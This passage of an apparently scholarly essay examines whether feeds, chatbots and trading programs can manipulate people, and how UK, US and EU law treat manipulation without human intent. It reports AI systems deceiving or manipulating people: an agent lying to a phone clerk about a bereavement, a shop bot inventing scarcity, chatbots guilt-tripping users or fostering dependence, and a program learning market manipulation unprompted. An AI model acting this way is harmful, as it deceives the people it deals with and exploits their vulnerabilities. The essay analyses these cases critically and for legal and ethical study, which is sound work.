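Perhaps nobody manipulated the viewers, and people who say that the feed did are speaking loosely. Pepp and her co-authors consider this possibility in their chapter of the volume edited by Jongepier and Klenk. They compare it to saying that a crime scene "suggests" or "shows" that a crime took place. We don't think the scene is conscious, but we can usefully treat it like a witness because it may be as good evidence as testimony.

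Speaking loosely of a machine as manipulative could help people predict what it will do. A woman who thinks her video feed is trying to keep her watching will expect it to offer something else gripping when she hides the political videos, and she will probably be right. But the comparison with a person can also mislead her. A human manipulator might back off if he realised she had seen through him, whereas the feed will carry on unless she changes what she watches or clicks.

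Calling the feed manipulative could also bring machines under moral scrutiny, because it encourages people to ask the questions they usually ask about manipulators, such as what weakness they exploit and who benefits. But if the word is only a metaphor, a company can dismiss the charge as not literally true.

A stricter option is to stop using the word for machines. Error theorists about a subject think that claims about it are false because the things those claims describe don't exist. An error theorist about machine manipulation would say that "the feed manipulated me" is false in the same way as "a witch soured the milk." They could keep the phrase as a convenient fiction, or drop it and describe what happened.

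We might not lose much by dropping the word "manipulate". "The feed keeps people watching by frightening them" is more informative than "the feed manipulates people". According to Jongepier and Klenk, Barnhill's chapter makes a related suggestion. When people call an online influence manipulative, she would rather ask what worries them about it, and whether that kind of influence is a problem, than argue over whether the word applies.

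### Whether people mean it

The loose-talk proposal is easier to accept if people already use the word loosely. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested something close to this in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, namely whether people who attribute guilty states of mind to machines mean it literally. They had 513 people in the United States each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee in some versions, a subcontracting company in others, and in the rest a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season led to serious illness or heavy rain prevented any harm.

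Participants rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted and wanted this to happen. They thought the action was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. The robot received somewhat less blame than the other two in most situations, but blame depended much more on what Jarvis knew than on what kind of agent it was. Knowledge accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4 per cent for the kind of agent.

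To test whether people were speaking loosely, Stuart and Kneer then asked them to rate four statements about the pollution: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people had meant only that the robot knew in a manner of speaking, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. Stuart and Kneer found no significant sign of such a preference and conclude that people were attributing real knowledge.

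This evidence is weaker than it looks. The versions where the robot knew stated this outright, so participants who agreed may just have been accepting the story. They could also agree with all four statements, so nobody had to choose between the literal wording and the loose one.

Knowing about pollution also has little to do with manipulation, for which having an aim matters more. Average ratings of whether Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater were below the midpoint of the scale for all three kinds of agent, even when Jarvis knew about the pollution. But the story gives nobody a reason to want pollution, so these ratings tell us little about whether people think machines have aims.

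Stuart and Kneer also summarise a more relevant earlier study by Kneer, in which people were as willing to attribute lies and deceptive intentions to robots as to humans, and blamed both to a similar degree. But other studies they review had different results. When a researcher asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no. In another study, people were unwilling to attribute artistic intentions to AI systems, though they accepted that the systems' products could be art.

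So people who say a machine deceives them may mean it literally, but they may not take the same view of a feed, which has no name or body and never speaks to them. These studies all predate ChatGPT, and people may think differently about machines now. Even if people do mean it literally, an error theorist can conclude that they are mistaken.

### Putting autonomy at risk

Graff proposes a complaint that applies whether or not anyone manipulated the viewers. On his autonomy risk view, an online influence is wrong in at least one respect if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained from it. He takes no position on whether such influence is manipulation. He treats the fault as negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company has wronged them whatever its intentions were.

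Graff uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to make one's own choices and shape one's own life. He thinks it requires at least being able to act for good reasons and making choices that fit one's longer-term projects and commitments. A feed can interfere with either for an evening, or gradually weaken the abilities they depend on. The table shows how this applies to a viewer of the propaganda feed who had planned to spend his evenings learning the guitar.

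| | Acting for good reasons | Keeping to his own projects |
|---|---|---|
| On a particular evening | A false report of a stolen election looks like a reason to join a march | The videos make him anxious, and he checks for news until midnight instead of practising |
| Over several months | He gets worse at telling true reports from false ones | He loses confidence that he can stick to a plan, and stops making them |

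Either effect in the last column could occur even if every video were accurate. A true report of a riot gives him some reason to follow the news. But if the feed shows him such reports whenever he is anxious, he may spend the year acting on reasons that have little to do with what he cares about most.

Graff argues that such risks are predictable whenever companies train feeds to maximise clicks or viewing time. The training takes no account of whether a video gives anyone a good reason to act. The program has detailed data about each user, such as scrolling and cursor movements, which may reveal a passing mood. Human moderators can remove some false reports, but they can't know which accurate video will upset which viewer, and trying to find out would invade the viewer's privacy.

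This makes the engineer's ignorance a much weaker excuse. A landlord who skips repairs can be at fault without knowing which beam will give way. Similarly, the company can be at fault without having foreseen that its feed would show calls for insurrection, so long as it should have known that a program trained this way was likely to exploit its users somehow. It could also have avoided this, for example by training the program to maximise something else.

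Nys and Engelen raise a difficulty for any view that focuses on the influence and leaves out intention. People are often swayed by things other than reasons, and we usually respect their decisions anyway. A viewer who closes the app may turn on a television channel that frightens him just as much. Graff answers that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that he only has to show that the feed creates an additional risk. Similarly, we can blame someone for exposing a worker to asbestos without knowing whether the worker will get cancer.

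But we know asbestos is dangerous because researchers have compared people exposed to it with people who weren't. Graff's argument needs a similar comparison, as he partly recognises when he writes that people must generally be better able to exercise autonomy away from these feeds. He offers his examples as illustrations, not comprehensive evidence, and describes the research on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive. To test the propaganda feed, the company could show some users the same accounts' videos in chronological order, and later ask both these users and those who saw the usual feed whether they were glad to have watched.

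Nys and Engelen also think a company can wrong people without making them less autonomous. They describe a keen runner who needs new shoes, and a company that uses its knowledge of what she values to steer her towards its own brand. Her choice is still her own, so they think any wrong lies in the company's intentions. If the shoes are good, she seems to have little to complain about, so Graff's view seems better here.

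The autonomy risk view does less well with deliberate harm. A landlord who saws through a beam does something worse than one who forgets to inspect it, even if the same tenants get hurt. Both are wrong on this view, but it doesn't explain why the first is worse. A company that frightened its viewers on purpose would deserve a harsher description than "negligent", and people who call it manipulative are trying to give one.

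### Changing the concept

Pepp and her co-authors also discuss revising the concept of manipulation so that it covers machines. Following the philosopher Sally Haslanger, they call this an ameliorative project, in which we ask what we need the concept for and look for the definition that would best serve those purposes. One purpose may be to identify, criticise and reduce certain worrying kinds of influence. They suggest that if our present concept leaves out programs that influence people in these ways, a broader one would serve us better. They would use their explanatory condition to define it, whether or not that condition fits what people mean by "manipulation" now.

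One reason to group the feed with human manipulators is that its bad influence is systematic. We have no reason to expect the stranger who upset Daniel to upset anyone else, but the feed will probably keep showing its videos until somebody changes it. The revised concept would also let us call the feed a manipulator without first deciding whether it or the company has a mind, though we would still need to know how the company trained it.

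A defender of the original argument can object that if "manipulation" has always required intention, giving the word a new meaning doesn't show that machines manipulated anyone in the old sense. That is true, but it may not matter much. Suppose a park bans vehicles and then extends its definition of "vehicle" to electric scooters. The new definition may well make people walking in the park safer, even though it doesn't show that scooters were vehicles all along.

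One drawback of the revision is that calling programs manipulators when they couldn't have known better may weaken the word as an accusation. This needn't be serious, because many words for harm apply to both people and things. Avalanches kill people, and we can still accuse a murderer of killing someone. But we would more often have to add that a manipulator acted deliberately, which the word alone may now convey.

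More worryingly, people who blame the feed might blame the company less. Stuart and Kneer mention earlier research in which the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. They hope one of their results might limit this effect. Participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain prevented the harm, which is the opposite of how people usually judge humans. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when something terrible happens, people may want to hold a human responsible.

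It is too early to rely on this result. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't. The participants also rated only Jarvis, so we can't tell whether those who excused the robot instead blamed the farm that was using it.

The better protection is to separate the question of who manipulated people from the question of who is to blame. In the Cardiff University post, Pepp and her co-authors call the algorithm the manipulator, but they hold companies responsible for taking enough precautions before releasing it. These claims are consistent. If a dog bites a postman because its owner left the gate open, the owner is to blame even though the dog did the biting.

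People can also manipulate without deserving blame, as toddlers do. So on the revised concept, the feed could have manipulated its viewers without anyone being to blame, if no reasonable precaution would have revealed what it was going to do. Similarly, the owner of a dog that has always been gentle may not be to blame the first time it bites someone. But the owner loses that excuse after the first bite, and the company loses it once it knows what the feed is showing.

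## How the law treats manipulation by machines

Some laws against misleading or manipulating people require intent and others don't, and the difference matters more when a machine does the misleading. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation only if she acts dishonestly, knows that what she says is or might be untrue or misleading, and intends to gain by it or to cause a loss. Nobody committed this offence when the software agent falsely told a phone company's clerk that its customer had recently been widowed, although a person who told the same lie could have. The customer wanted a lower bill but didn't know what the agent was writing. The agent may have had something like the required state of mind, but it isn't a legal person and can't commit an offence.

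Legislators can close this gap by dropping the intent requirement, but the rule may then cover people who did nothing seriously wrong.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is aimed specifically at manipulation by machines. It has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published that month, divide it into four conditions:

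1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
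4. The result causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers both the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, which is whoever uses it professionally.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, and at least one law firm has read it that way. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says that a purposefully manipulative technique is prohibited only if the provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. But the Commission wrote in its guidelines that neither the provider, the deployer nor the system needs to intend harm. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* is closer to the guidelines and warns businesses that some of the Act's bans can apply regardless of what they intended or knew.

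The Commission doesn't require an intention to harm people, or even an intention to manipulate them. It defines purposefully manipulative techniques as ones designed to influence or control people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. The ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, a system might learn such techniques because its training data contains many examples of them, or because they earn good ratings from the people who judge its replies.

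This is broader than the explanatory condition Pepp and her co-authors propose. An assistant that merely picked up its line about loneliness from novels wouldn't meet that condition, but the Commission's remark about training data suggests the line could still count as purposefully manipulative.

Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. This is a strange test of purpose, because two companies could release identical assistants that produce the same guilt trips for the same reasons, and only the careless company's assistant would count as purposefully manipulative. The exception makes more sense as a rule about the company's fault than as a description of what its system is doing.

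### Objective or effect

The original proposal for the Act covered only systems intended to change people's behaviour. The final text also covers systems that have this effect without being intended to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits some users' weaknesses and talks them into punishing exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider has not taken adequate precautions, even though it meant the chatbot to be helpful.

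The Commission also accepts that the objective may be the system's own. The Act defines AI systems partly by their explicit or implicit objectives, and the guidelines treat manipulation as a possible implicit objective even if nobody programmed it. A regulator could use the formal tests for functional intent to look for such an objective, but will seldom need to because showing the effect is enough.

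Intention still plays some part in the Act. According to recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors external to the system (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in his own life that the provider couldn't have known about. The recital seems to imply that authorities may sometimes assume an intention when the distortion comes from the system itself.

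The provider's intent matters less than whether it could have foreseen the harm. To decide whether harm was reasonably likely, the Commission would have authorities consider whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen it and whether they took steps to prevent it. The engineer behind the propaganda feed couldn't escape the ban just by showing that he never foresaw the result. He would have a better defense if he showed that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen it, or that he had tested the program and added safeguards.

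The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Courts could still give "purposefully" a narrower meaning, and the Commission advises interpreting the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Significant harm

Many of the machines that seem most clearly manipulative would be legal under Article 5(1)(a) because they do too little harm. The coat shop's bot lies to customers about scarcity, but buying an unneeded coat is hardly a significant harm. The phone company loses only a few pounds. A man who watches frightening videos instead of practising the guitar has a complaint, but probably not one under this provision unless the habit seriously damages his health or causes some other serious loss.

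Under the guidelines, the factors for judging harm include how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Serious injuries count, unlike bruises. Psychological harm can also count, including harm that builds up slowly, as when a companion app makes its users emotionally dependent and some become suicidal. The propaganda feed could meet the threshold if it was reasonably likely to push viewers into violence.

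The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the combined conditions for setting a high threshold and including some highly subjective elements. For example, regulators may have to decide whether a technique has influenced how someone forms opinions and values. The Forum says political profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm.

The threshold is also difficult to apply to chatbots. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot can worsen a user's mental state over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Act covers harm that accumulates, but there may be no single message that looks like the cause. Krook mentions a British man whose chatbot reassured him that he wasn't mad for wanting to assassinate the queen and told him they would be "together forever". Most sentences in such a conversation would look harmless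 out of context.

The draft of June 2023 covered distortions of behaviour. Franklin and colleagues wanted it to cover distortions of preferences too, because a system can change what a person likes long before he acts on it. Suppose a man comes to enjoy watching other people gamble because of his feed, and he places his first bet eight months later. A regulator looking for a distorted decision might find nothing at first, and by the time the man bets, he may be doing just what he wants. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The guidelines partly meet the objection by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but those effects must still lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have taken.

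### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, seems to have left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged, but it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual material depicting real people without their consent. According to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, a provider breaks the new bans if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system is built and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The legislators thus made intent and carelessness separate grounds for liability. A similar amendment to Article 5(1)(a) would remove much of the confusion about "purposefully".

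These bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce them, and people can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

No decision under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have been published by then. In August 2026, the AI Office gained powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chat assistants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. But the office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August, concern security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First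 Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, when it investigated the platform X in January 2026 over sexual images made with X's Grok tool.

Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have also had to identify themselves as automated. The Commission hopes that this and the other labelling rules will reduce manipulation. Krook doubts they will, citing growing evidence that such labels can deepen people's trust in a system. A user can also feel guilty about leaving a chatbot even when she knows it is a machine.

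### Orders placed in order to cancel them

Financial law has dealt with programs that mislead others for longer than any AI law has. In financial law, "manipulation" means interfering with a market's prices and trading rather than with a person, and it may harm investors who never noticed it. But some methods work by giving other traders a false impression, so they are useful for comparison.

In spoofing, a trader places orders he doesn't want anyone to accept. Suppose a contract is trading at $100 and he wants to buy ten for less. He places a small order to buy at $99.90 and several large orders to sell at slightly higher prices. The large orders make it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders, or their programs, lower their prices. His small order goes through, and he cancels the large ones before anyone can buy from him. He can then do the same in reverse to sell at a profit.

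The American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Only the intent makes this punishable, because honest traders also place and cancel orders all day as prices change. Under the regulator's 2013 guidance, recklessness isn't enough.

Intent was fairly easy to prove in *United States v. Coscia*, the first criminal conviction under this provision. Michael Coscia had commissioned two programs to trade futures in 2011. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted them to act like a decoy and pump the market. The programs placed both small and large orders, but cancelled the large ones after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone began to accept them. On one exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders went through but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. A jury convicted him in 2015, and a federal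 appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

Coscia had the plan, and the design of the programs he commissioned was evidence of it, so nobody had to decide whether the programs themselves intended anything.

A program that learns to trade may leave no such evidence. In *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta reports a simulation in which a program learned to manipulate prices without being told to, because that was the most profitable strategy it found. He used a genetic algorithm, which tries out many strategies, keeps the more profitable ones and varies them. The program's trades could move prices in the simulation, so it could profit from its own effect on them. A simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and the result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But it does show that someone who builds a program only to make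 a profit could end up with one that manipulates the market.

If such a program learned to spoof on a real exchange, its owner's emails might contain no mention of decoys. An investigator could still test the program, for instance by checking whether it placed its large orders when it couldn't cancel them. If it stopped placing them, the orders would seem to depend on its ability to cancel them. That might establish functional intent, but American prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company had the intent the law requires. They might fail even if the owner had vaguely suspected what the program was doing.

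The intent requirement could also encourage firms to use programs they don't understand. A bank that tells a human trader to spoof risks prosecution. It may get the same profits with less risk by telling a program to make money without asking how.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation largely avoids the problem of proving intent. It defines market manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it specifically mentions algorithmic trading. A trader can defend himself by showing that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, but the authorities needn't prove that he meant to mislead anyone. A separate directive requires member states to criminalize intentional market manipulation, at least in serious cases. So a European firm whose program learned to spoof could face an administrative penalty,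 while criminal punishment under the directive's minimum rules would depend on intent.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Courts sometimes have to decide what a party knew when only its program was active. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left the market with almost no orders. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, because its programmer had set an extreme fallback price for a market with too few orders. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

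Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake about the price. This argument required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades. The court reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic: it always responded to the same inputs in the same way, as its programmer had arranged. The court therefore looked to the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades. Most of the judges found that he hadn't known of any such mistake or set out to exploit one, and B2C2 won on this point.

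Asking what the programmer knew suits a program whose behaviour he chose. It would be much less useful if a learning program had discovered that faulty exchanges accept absurd prices. The programmer might never have thought about faulty exchanges, so a court that considered only his knowledge would nearly always find that nobody had the relevant knowledge.

A court might instead ask what the program knew, for instance by checking whether it raised its price only when it detected a fault. But that would require agreement on what counts as knowledge in a program. Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, preferred to ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test works the same way for learning programs and ordinary ones because it doesn't depend on anyone's actual state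 of mind.

### Misleading consumers

Consumer law is the easiest law to apply to the coat shop's bot. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone. The message that only two coats are left meets this test if the warehouse is full. The test applies in the same way whether the owner wrote the message, the bot learned it, or an automated A/B test selected it because it sold more coats.

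The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is similar. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on the AI Act that, under the directive, a practice need only be likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. The Commission suggests using the directive to interpret the Act's phrase "material distortion". But it also allows authorities to consider specific individuals when a system tailors its influence so closely that considering the average person is of little use. This would matter for a model that gave bad advice only to the most susceptible 2 per cent of its users.

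Rules about deception are much less helpful when the influence relies on emotions. The propaganda feed can frighten its viewers without making a false claim. A chatbot's remark that it will be lonely is arguably false, but it may affect users even if they don't believe it. Consumer law also has rules against unfair or aggressive practices, but these are harder to apply than a ban on misleading claims about stock.

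The table compares what the various rules require, and what happens if a program learns the conduct without anyone having wanted it to.

| Rule | State of mind required | If a program learns the conduct unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| UK fraud by false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge, and intent to gain or cause loss | No offence unless a person also has this state of mind |
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order | No offence unless a person or company has the intent |
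| EU Market Abuse Regulation | None | The firm can be liable for misleading signals |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | None, on the Commission's reading | Prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely and the other conditions are met |
| US ban on deceptive practices | None | The business can be liable if the claim is likely to mislead |

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose extending the approach in the last three rows to other areas of law. They assume that existing AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, and worry that rules requiring intent could let people who use AI escape liability. They would hold those people to objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Reasonable care would usually be enough, but a company whose program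 did the work of a trusted adviser would owe its clients the same high standard of care as a human adviser.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. If he is a public figure, American law requires him to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for such a state of mind in a language model. They would look instead at whether its designers took reasonable care, for instance by testing it, filtering its output and warning users. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a dishonest journalist. A person who prompted the model and then published its answer would still be subject to most of the ordinary rules, because people have intentions.

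This makes the standard stricter for the model's designers than for a human speaker, and Ayres and Balkin defend the difference. The law often requires proof of a speaker's state of mind because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet about things the public should hear. A program doesn't censor itself out of fear, and it has no liberty to protect.

But the company that trains the program does fear lawsuits, and it can stop the program from discussing any subject. An assistant that refused to discuss politicians' criminal records would protect the company but harm voters. Ayres and Balkin consider a related objection, that listeners also have rights, and reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker just because his audience wanted to hear him. That reply doesn't help much here, since the worry is that the company would suppress true statements along with false ones. Their better answer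 is that they ask only for reasonable care, so a company wouldn't be liable for every false statement. A court could consider the value of an informative assistant when deciding what care was reasonable.

Ayres and Balkin also propose that the law should, where necessary, presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In the phone company's case, the agent or its makers could foresee that the clerk would believe the story, so a court could treat the lie as intentional without examining how the agent works.

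However, the presumption would be much too broad as a general account of manipulation. An assistant that truthfully tells a patient about the risks of an operation will foreseeably frighten him, but it would be absurd to conclude that it set out to do so. A court that drew that conclusion would lose the distinction between Annette, who wanted her neighbour's house to burn, and Blane, who could only have foreseen it. The presumption works best where something else, such as a false statement, already makes the conduct objectionable.

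### What intent is for

Gervais and Nay object that Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far the law has already moved away from people's mental states. They distinguish several purposes of intent in law. In contract law, it separates binding promises from jokes. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he had been joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. In criminal law, intent helps determine how much blame someone deserves. In the law of civil wrongs, it marks especially risky conduct, and a person who was substantially certain that harm would follow can count as having intended it.

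Some scholars conclude that courts should decide whether treating a machine's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule they are applying. Courts already do something similar with companies when they attribute an employee's state of mind to the company, or even combine what several employees knew. Treating a machine this way wouldn't make it a legal person, and the people it acts for would remain responsible.

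Gervais and Nay set out to show that machines can behave in the ways courts treat as signs of intent. They gave a software agent the task of building a small web server, then sabotaged its work. Over fifty trials, they introduced four kinds of fault, including missing components and file errors. The agent rarely just repeated a failed command, and usually tried another method. It sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. It succeeded more often with all four kinds of fault than in the mildest trials, apparently because it abandoned its first approach completely and found a new one.

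This is decent evidence of persistence, which Bratman also considered important to intention, but it comes from a single harmless task. An agent that keeps trying to build a server might still drop a lie as soon as someone questioned it. The finding would bear more directly on manipulation if the obstacle had been a suspicious person rather than a missing file.

In practice, the two proposals often lead to the same result. Under both, the people behind the agent would have to answer the phone company's complaint. The proposals differ more over spoofing. Gervais and Nay could treat the program's orders as intentional for some purposes and attribute them to the bank, whereas Ayres and Balkin would mainly ask whether the bank had taken reasonable care. If the bank had tested its program thoroughly and been unlucky, it seems fair to take back the profits but excessive to call the bank an intentional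 wrongdoer.

Gervais and Nay also describe a change in how American courts treat software. Courts traditionally regarded it as information or a service, so a person it injured had to prove negligence tied to a specific human error. Some courts now analyse AI systems as designed products. In cases such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death lawsuit against a chatbot company, a family can therefore argue that the chatbot's design was dangerous without having to show that any employee wanted to cause harm.

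### Punishment

The case for requiring intent is strongest where the penalty is prison. A court can make a company repay its customers or change its program without condemning anyone, but a criminal conviction condemns the person convicted. It would be unjust to imprison an engineer for spoofing because her program learned to do it without her wanting or expecting it. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court similarly refused to let the government convict a man of stealing its property without proof of criminal intent. Courts may infer intent from a person's actions, as they did with Coscia, but it must be that person's intent.

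Ayres and Balkin defend objective standards by arguing that programs have no liberty for a requirement of intent to protect. But a person who could go to prison for a program's trades does have liberty to protect. The proposal is therefore more convincing for compensation and regulation than for serious crimes, where requiring only a failure of reasonable care, rather than purpose, would make a careless engineer as guilty as a deliberate fraudster.

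People can still be held responsible for what their programs do if the law keeps the intent requirement. Gervais and Nay favour targeted use of offences based on recklessness and endangerment, which concern the decision to release a dangerous system. Courts can also treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of an inconvenient fact, as equivalent to knowledge. This would help in a case against a company that stopped reading reports on its own feed. If an engineer sees from her records that the program cancels nearly every large order just before anyone can accept it, and leaves it running because the profits are good, she can no longer attribute the spoofing to the program alone.
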